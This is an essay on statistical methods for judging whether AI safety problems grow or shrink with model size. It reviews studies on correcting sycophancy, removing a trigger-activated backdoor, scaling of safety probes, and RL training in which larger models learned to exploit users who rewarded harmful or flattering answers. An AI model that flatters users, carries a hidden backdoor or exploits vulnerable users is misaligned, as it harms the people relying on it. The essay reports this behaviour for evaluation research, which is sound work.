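The sycophancy estimate of 0.89 falls just inside the "scaling helps" band, but its interval overlaps all three bands, so the rule allows no verdict. Before any correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. An ordinary size trend would therefore show sycophancy getting much worse, but the effort needed to correct it does not clearly grow faster than model size.

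The truthfulness result depends on where the models started. Their rate of false answers before training fell from 53% at 0.5B to 12% at 72B, so the largest model was already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, up from 0.09 with the original target and a slightly simpler rule, and the verdict became undetermined. Much of the apparent advantage of large models therefore came from their better starting point. The exponent for stated dispositions barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.44.

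The sycophancy test at 72B shows how much one seed can matter. The first run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to meet the target, and the exponent between 32B and 72B was 4.1. This looked like a sharp rise in the number of examples needed at the largest size. After seeing the result, Canale added two more seeds at 72B, and both met the target within 128 to 256 examples, a sixteenth as many. With all three seeds, the exponent for models from 7B up fell from 1.22 to 0.93. The verdict for the whole range stayed undetermined, with an exponent of 0.83.

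The choice of questions also added uncertainty. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 questions, which Canale repeated with different user opinions. Allowing for this widened the interval to 0.30–1.49.

Removing the backdoor took 128 to 256 training examples at every size when the examples included the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Most of those runs never reached the target, so there was again no exponent to estimate. The backdoor was in a frozen adapter that the safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

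### Effort that grows faster at larger sizes

For both risks with a verdict, the exponent was higher among the larger models. The exponent for stated dispositions was 0.48 over the full range and 0.71 for models of 3B and larger. In a curved fit, it was 0.99 at 72B (interval 0.63 to 1.33). The verdicts apply to the range as a whole, and most of the advantage comes from the smaller models.

Canale proves that this happens whenever the total effort is a sum of several power laws with different exponents. Suppose that, with size in billions of parameters, one part of the problem takes 10 × size^0.3 units of effort and another takes size^1.2. The total is 11 at 1B and 36 at 10B. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.51 and predicts a total of 117 at 100B. The actual total is 291, because the second part starts small but eventually makes up most of the effort.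 In such cases, fits on small models always underestimate the effort for larger ones. Real effort need not follow this pattern, and some problems may level off or disappear as models grow.

### The replication on Qwen3

Canale then repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B parameters, using the same code, data and decision rule. These sizes span only 1.4 orders of magnitude, short of the two that his protocol requires, because the 32B model has no public base version.

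Both verdicts were again "scaling helps". The exponent was −0.53 for truthfulness (widened interval −1.33 to 0.00) and 0.30 for dispositions (interval −0.43 to 0.82). Both results replicated by the rule he had set in advance.

The disposition result, however, depends on the smallest model. The 0.6B model never met the target because it lost too much general knowledge during the correction, so its cost is treated as higher than any that Canale measured, which flattens the fitted line. Without this model, the exponent rises to 0.85, with an ordinary 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20. Keeping the model but dropping the MMLU requirement gives an exponent of 0.59 and makes the verdict undetermined. The truthfulness verdict holds both without the smallest model and when the target is half of each model's starting rate.

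The verdict on truthfulness is therefore fragile in Qwen2.5, and the verdict on dispositions is fragile in Qwen3. Canale says that neither of his studies carried out the full protocol, which requires a verdict to hold under two measures of effort and with both a fixed and a stronger evaluator. The Qwen models of different sizes also differ in depth, width and original training settings, so these exponents compare released models and don't isolate the effect of size. The computing for the whole project cost about $360, so a sweep like this is within reach of outsiders.

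### Safety probes and the case for short series

Canale's exponents are uncertain because his measurements scatter widely. When measurements scatter less, a few models can be enough to estimate an exponent. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* is the best evidence for this. It trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labelled examples per model. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that made one of them harmful or false.

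The probe's error is one minus the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. An error of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the seven Qwen2.5 models, the error on a test of factual statements fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and every model was within 0.012 of the fitted line. In the other four families, every model was within 0.018 of its family's line, but this is weak evidence for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3, which have only two and three sizes in the study, respectively.

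Several features of the design keep the scatter low. Each score uses 36,000 test examples and averages three seeds. The answer to each example is known in advance, so no judge model has to mark a response. Base models also haven't had the post-training in which developers set different refusal policies. (A low probe error does not mean that the model itself behaves safely.)

Predicting the error of a model left out of the fit is a stronger test than small residuals. The study fitted its laws to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up, across six tasks and three families. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. For Qwen2.5 with the maximum number of labels, the laws' predictions were within 0.02 in 7 of 12 cases when the fit used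 three models and in 10 of 12 when it used six.

However, a margin of 0.02 is generous for large models. On the fitted Qwen2.5 line for factual statements, the error falls by only about 0.012 between 32B and 72B, so a forecast of no change would also have been within 0.02. The comparison with the two-point line is therefore more informative than the 72% alone.

Small residuals make the slope estimate more precise because the standard error of a slope is proportional to the scatter around the line. The Qwen2.5 line has an exponent of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.02, so each doubling of size multiplies the error by roughly 0.83 to 0.89. This estimate is precise enough to plan a probe for another Qwen2.5 model.

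A line fitted to one family is much less useful for predicting the next family, because small residuals contain no information about how the lines differ between families. Testing a hundred more sizes of Qwen2.5 would make its line more precise without revealing anything about Qwen3.5. The Qwen3.5 factor of 0.76 per doubling is outside the Qwen2.5 interval, even though the same company made both families.

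The relevant sample for a new family is the five published slopes, which correspond to factors of 0.76, 0.79, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.93 per doubling. If the next family's exponent comes from the same normal distribution as these five, its 95% prediction interval runs from a factor of 0.65 to 1.09, which includes the possibility that probes get slightly worse with size. The interval is rough because two of the five slopes are based on only two or three models each, and two of the families share a developer. It is several times as wide as the interval for Qwen2.5, and only data from more families would narrow it much.

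### One training recipe in three environments

The direction of a size effect can also depend on the situation a model trains in. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 instruction-tuned models from 0.5B to 14B with the same reinforcement learning procedure, using three seeds for each. The models earned rewards for pleasing simulated users. Half the users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice or agreement with their politics, and the other half preferred sound advice or a balanced answer.

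A separate judge model scored how far each response went along with the harmful choice or the user's politics. The main measure is the largest difference between the two user groups' scores at any point in training. A large difference means the model learned to exploit the users who rewarded bad behaviour.

| Environment | Rank correlation of model size with exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
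| General advice chatbot | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapy chatbots and less safe in the other two environments. A researcher who tested only one environment could have reported either trend with a p-value below 0.05, depending on which environment they chose.

The political result is the least certain. Eshuijs and colleagues report correlations between 0.12 and 0.56 when they leave out one model at a time. The correlation across all models, 0.72, should fall within or near that range but is well above it, so one of the published figures is probably wrong. The other two correlations lie within their leave-one-out ranges and stay strong whichever model is left out.

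Every model received the same added training, but the starting models came from five families, and only Qwen1.5 had more than two sizes in the study. The correlations therefore partly reflect differences between developers. Even within Qwen1.5, the 4B model is an exception to the therapy trend. It showed no exploitation in the first half of training, then overtook both smaller models, while the 7B and 14B models stayed well below them.

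Testing the models before this training would not have predicted the reversal. Larger models looked safer at that stage, with correlations between size and exploitation of −0.54, −0.49 and −0.43 in the three environments, though none of the correlations was statistically significant.

To find out what reversed the trend, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice environment step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The correlation came close to the therapy result only after they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. They suggest that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at picking up subtle signs of what a user wants to hear.

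Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7B base models, from Qwen1.5 and Llama 2, as therapy chatbots. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models, although chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. They conclude that the protection comes from safety training, not size. This is good evidence that a 7B model needs safety training to resist this pressure, but it doesn't rule out a role for size, because the same safety training could work better in a larger model.

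## How to report a trend from few models

Benchmark papers rarely report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review in which 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that many comparisons lack the analysis a strong claim would need, but that this doesn't make every reported difference noise.

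Bean and colleagues recommend that a paper report its sample size, justify its statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. That is good advice for comparing two models, but a trend needs more because its sample size is the number of models. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) shows how easily the two kinds of sample size get confused. It answers "No" to a checklist question about error bars and explains that statistical errors are very likely negligible with nine models and 16 datasets. A trend across those models would still have only nine points, because adding datasets doesn't add models.

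### What to print

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every model as a labelled point, with its size, release date and score error | Readers can spot an odd model or a change of generation |
| The scores in a table, with the number of prompts | Other researchers can refit the line and pool it with others |
| The number of models, next to the slope | A correlation of 0.9 means little with four models and a lot with eight |
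| The slope's unit and interval, and the method behind the interval | Slopes per doubling and per decade differ by a factor of 3.3, and some methods give intervals that are too narrow |
| The slope without each model in turn | One model may create the whole trend |
| The slope with other measures of size and other score scales | The choice can change the slope or even its sign |
| The number of developers, benchmarks and categories examined | The steepest of many slopes is usually exaggerated |

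Some published studies do much of this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* gives n = 46 beside its correlation between size and violation rate, and colours the points in its plot by model family. Zhang and colleagues state their slopes in percentage points per order of magnitude and explain how they calculated the intervals.

Error bars need a label too. According to a checklist for machine learning papers reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), researchers should state what variation the error bars capture, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. In a size trend, a bar on a point usually shows variation from the choice of prompts, while a band around the line should show the scatter between models. Readers will confuse the two unless the caption distinguishes them.

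Score errors are hardest to estimate when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an unsafe rate of 0% on the toxicity prompts in *SSP-Bench*. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time. If every answer is safe, every sample has an unsafe rate of 0%, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends first adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. In its simulations, this gave acceptable coverage at every sample size.

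A report should give the number of prompts for each model, because it may differ. The deployed safety test in *SSP-Bench* has 1,768 prompts. On ethical and sensitive topics, the unsafe rates of models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are multiples of 1/66, consistent with 66 prompts. The four Gemma 3 rates fit 21 prompts instead, so those models seem to have answered a different set. This wouldn't distort the Gemma slope if all four models answered the same set, but it does weaken comparisons with other families.

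Unreadable answers can cause similar problems. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for studies that use language models to screen research papers, recommends counting invalid outputs and stating how they are scored. It also recommends publishing the full counts for every model, dataset and prompt so that others can recalculate the results.

Refitting with another measure of size is quick and sometimes changes the slope a lot. In Canale's reanalysis of Pythia, the exponent for the cost of robustness fell from 0.60 to 0.45 when he left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. These make up a larger share of the parameters in small models, so leaving them out widens the range of sizes.

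### A candid caveat about five and six models

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a good but incomplete caveat. The study compared brain scans of people thinking of creative uses for everyday objects with the internal activity of 24 language models given the same instructions. A model counts as aligned with the brain if objects that produce similar activity in one also tend to produce similar activity in the other.

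Across all 24 models, the correlation between model size and alignment with one brain network was 0.55. Leaving out one model at a time gave correlations from 0.45 to 0.61, and the rank correlation was 0.65. The p-value was corrected for the three correlations chosen as the main results.

Because a pooled correlation mixes the effect of size with differences between developers, Ismayilzada and colleagues also calculated the correlation within two model families. It was 0.90 for five Gemma 3 models (p = 0.04) and 0.89 for six Qwen2.5 models (p = 0.02). They state how many models each correlation uses and warn that the Qwen2.5 result is sensitive to the two largest models, 32B and 72B.

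The warning is useful, but reporting intervals and refits would make it more precise. With five models and a correlation of 0.90, the 95% interval for the slope runs from 11% to 189% of the estimate. With six models and a correlation of 0.89, it runs from 29% to 171%. Both trends are probably real, but their slopes are very uncertain.

How strongly large models affect the fit also depends on the scale used for model size. Ismayilzada and colleagues appear to have used plain parameter counts, which would give the 72B model a leverage of about 0.85, close to the maximum of 1. On a log scale, its leverage would be about 0.49. A table of sizes would also clear up a small inconsistency. The paper's text says that four of the six Qwen2.5 models are below 10B, but its list of models includes only three.

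### Choosing an interval

The Gemma 3 slope from *SSP-Bench* has a different interval under each of the usual methods.

| Method | Estimate (points per decade) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| t interval | 6.8 | −1.7 to 15.2 |
| Bootstrap over models | 6.8 | −3.1 to 14.7 |
| Bayesian, prior standard deviation of 5 | 5.5 | −2.0 to 9.6 |
| Bayesian, prior standard deviation of 2 | 1.8 | −2.4 to 5.7 |

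The t interval is the best default. Four points are too few to check its assumptions about the errors, but the alternatives have worse problems or need more information.

The bootstrap over models draws as many models as the family has, with replacement, fits a line to each draw and keeps the middle 95% of the slopes. With four models, there are 256 possible draws. Four of them contain only one model, so they have no slope. For each pair of models, 14 of the other 252 draws (5.6%) contain both models and no others, which is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end. Since every fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs, the interval always runs from the lowest slope between two models to the highest. For Gemma 3, those are the slope from 12B to 27B and the slope from 4B to 12B.

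A "95%" bootstrap interval misses the true slope whenever the errors happen to rise or fall steadily with size. If the errors are random, this happens one time in 12 with four models and one time in 3 with three, so the interval's actual coverage is 92% and 67%, respectively.

The bootstrap has the same weakness in simpler problems. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) says people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones, which he calls backward. For the average of strongly skewed data, he finds the t interval more accurate than the basic bootstrap interval up to a sample size of 34. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) shows that one bootstrap interval for an average is typically shorter than the interval calculated with a known standard deviation, even though knowing the standard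 deviation should make an interval shorter.

More elaborate fits can use the t distribution too. Canale could not use ordinary least squares for Pythia because he knew the cost of each run only to within a range. In simulations of his design, the standard large-sample cut-off gave 90% to 92% coverage, while one based on the t distribution gave 93% to 96%.

A permutation test doesn't assume normal errors. It assigns the scores to the sizes in every possible order and finds the share of orders that give a slope at least as steep as the real one. Doubling that share allows for trends in either direction. For Gemma 3, two of the 24 orders give such a slope, so p = 4/24, or 0.17. The smallest possible p-value is the chance of a perfect ordering in either direction, which is 1 in 12 with four models and 1 in 60 with five, so the test needs at least five models to reach the 5% level. With five or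 more, it is a good check on the t interval.

A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, which describes the slopes the researcher considered plausible beforehand. Both priors in the table are normal distributions centred on zero. Under the first prior, slopes of 5 points per decade are unremarkable, while under the second, most slopes are below 2. Changing the prior reduces the estimate from 5.5 to 1.8. With a flat prior and the usual assumptions about the scatter, the Bayesian interval is identical to the t interval.

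A paper that gives a Bayesian interval for a trend fitted to only a few models should state the prior and show the result under at least one other prior. The most defensible prior is based on the slopes fitted to other developers' models on the same test, which makes the method a form of shrinkage.

### Claims that size makes no difference

An interval from −10 to 12 points per tenfold increase in model size is compatible with no trend, but also with large effects in either direction. Papers often describe a trend as flat when its interval includes zero. Jindal and colleagues, for example, conclude from the lack of an apparent trend in their plot that larger models are not inherently safer.

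An equivalence test can support a claim of no trend. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest slope that would be too small to matter in either direction. Two one-sided tests at the 5% level check whether the slope is below the upper margin and above the lower one. Both tests pass exactly when the slope's 90% confidence interval lies within the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves 5% in each tail, matching the level of each test.

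With a margin of 2 points per tenfold increase in model size, the Gemma 3 unsafe rates on the new prompts in *SSP-Bench* and those on the older leaderboard lead to different conclusions about the size trend.

| Test | Slope | p-value for zero slope | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | 6.8 | 0.07 | 1.1 to 12.5 | Undetermined |
| Older leaderboard | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.2 to 1.3 | Practically flat |

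Neither slope is significant at the 5% level, and the p-values are almost the same. But only the older leaderboard supports a claim of no meaningful trend, because its scores lie close enough to the fitted line to give a narrow interval. This comparison is only an illustration, because a proper test would fix the margin before anyone saw the scores. When every model scores above 92%, the trend may also be flat because scores have little room to rise.

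Few families will pass. Even with a fitted slope of exactly zero, a family with the Gemma 3 sizes needs scatter below about 0.7 points around the line to pass with a margin of 2. Most results will be "undetermined", and a paper should use that word, as in Canale's decision rule.

"Flat" can also mean "less steep than something else". Zhang and colleagues call safety awareness "relatively flat" across sizes, although its slope (for safety intention) is clearly above zero. Their data better support the claim that safety awareness improves much more slowly than planning ability as models grow. Its slope is 0.17 times that of planning ability, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.34.

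### Publishing weak trends

Few of these trends are conclusive, but the unclear slopes are still useful to anyone who pools results. If papers print only slopes whose intervals exclude zero, the average published slope will be too steep, and shrinkage will pull new estimates toward that inflated average. Four scores fit on one line of a table, and later researchers may not be able to recreate them after a service withdraws a model or a judge changes.

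Researchers should label these trends "exploratory" if they found them by looking through the scores, and "confirmatory" only if they fixed the family, test, size measure and analysis in advance, preferably in a public registration. Canale's protocol adds the stopping rules, the equivalence margin and a policy for deviations to that list. He discloses as a deviation that his registered code calculated the widened intervals only for the main Pythia analysis, and that he calculated the others afterwards with the same functions. Someone who notices a trend in Gemma 3 can't register it retroactively, but can register a forecast for a family that hasn't been released yet.

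The main objection to publishing exploratory trends is that readers and headline writers drop the caveat. It can disappear even within a paper. The abstract of *SSP-Bench* mentions "hidden within-family regressions", in the plural, but the main text discusses only the Gemma 3 family and gives two of its four safety scores. Ismayilzada and colleagues argue in their main text that differences between families may weaken a size effect in the pooled data, and cite the positive Gemma 3 correlation as evidence. They report in an appendix that this correlation comes from five models.

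It's better to keep weak trends out of titles, abstracts and headings, but still report the scores. A caveat is less likely to get lost when it's part of the claim, so "among four Gemma 3 models" is safer than a general statement with a limitation several pages later.

### When to leave out the line

A fitted line draws the eye and suggests that a trend exists, even when the caption says otherwise. Printing only the labelled points is better in these cases:

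- The family has two models. The line would add nothing to the difference between them.
- The family has three models, unless the researcher planned the comparison and prints the interval.
- The slope changes sign when one model is left out.
- The scores clearly rise and then fall, or the reverse.
- The sizes are guesses or product tiers.
- The developer made the small and large models in different ways, as DeepSeek did with its R1 series.

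Even a justified trend line should stop at the smallest and largest models in the fit, unless the paper makes a forecast and draws the prediction interval.

### Rewriting the Gemma 3 claim

The main text of *SSP-Bench* says that "dynamic safety drops by 8.3% from 1B (93.8%) to 27B (85.5%)". ("Dynamic" refers to the newly generated prompts.) The drop is in percentage points, and the sentence leaves out the two middle models. A version that follows the standard might read:

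> Four Gemma 3 models, released together, had unsafe rates of 6.2% (1B), 8.6% (4B), 15.6% (12B) and 14.5% (27B) on newly generated harmful prompts. A fitted line rises by 6.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters (n = 4, 95% t interval −1.7 to 15.2). Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 5.9 to 8.5 points. On an older, fixed leaderboard, the slope is 0.7 points. The Qwen3.5 models, also tested at several sizes, were 98% to 99% safe on the new prompts. The Gemma 3 result is exploratory and covers one family.

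The researchers would still need to add the number of prompts and the score errors, and change the last sentence if they had planned the comparison.

*SSP-Bench* also offers an explanation for the trend. Manual inspection of answers to a separate set of attack prompts found that the 27B model tends to begin with an ethical disclaimer and then provide the harmful content in full. This is worth reporting as a description of how the model fails, but to explain the trend, the researchers would need to count such answers at all four sizes.

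The rewritten claim is not a prediction about later models. The line fitted to Gemma 3 gives an unsafe rate of 16% at 31B, with a 95% prediction interval from 4% to 28%. Gemma 4 31B had a rate of 20% on the same benchmark, which is inside the interval, but the interval is so wide that this is only weak evidence that the line predicts later models. Whether a new generation appears safer can also depend on the test. *SSP-Bench* finds Gemma 4 31B less safe than Gemma 3 27B, whereas in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4.

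The last example in the table is invented, because the Gemma 3 scores cannot support a claim of that kind.

| Type of claim | Evidence it needs | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Scores for the named models on the named test | "Among four Gemma 3 models, the two larger ones gave more unsafe answers on this benchmark." |
| Prediction | A prediction interval, and preferably a successful forecast for a model outside the fit | "If the straight line holds, an 8B Gemma 3 model would have an unsafe rate between 2% and 22%." |
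| Effect of size | A controlled size sweep with repeated training runs | "With this training recipe, ten times the parameters raised the unsafe rate by 3 to 6 points." |
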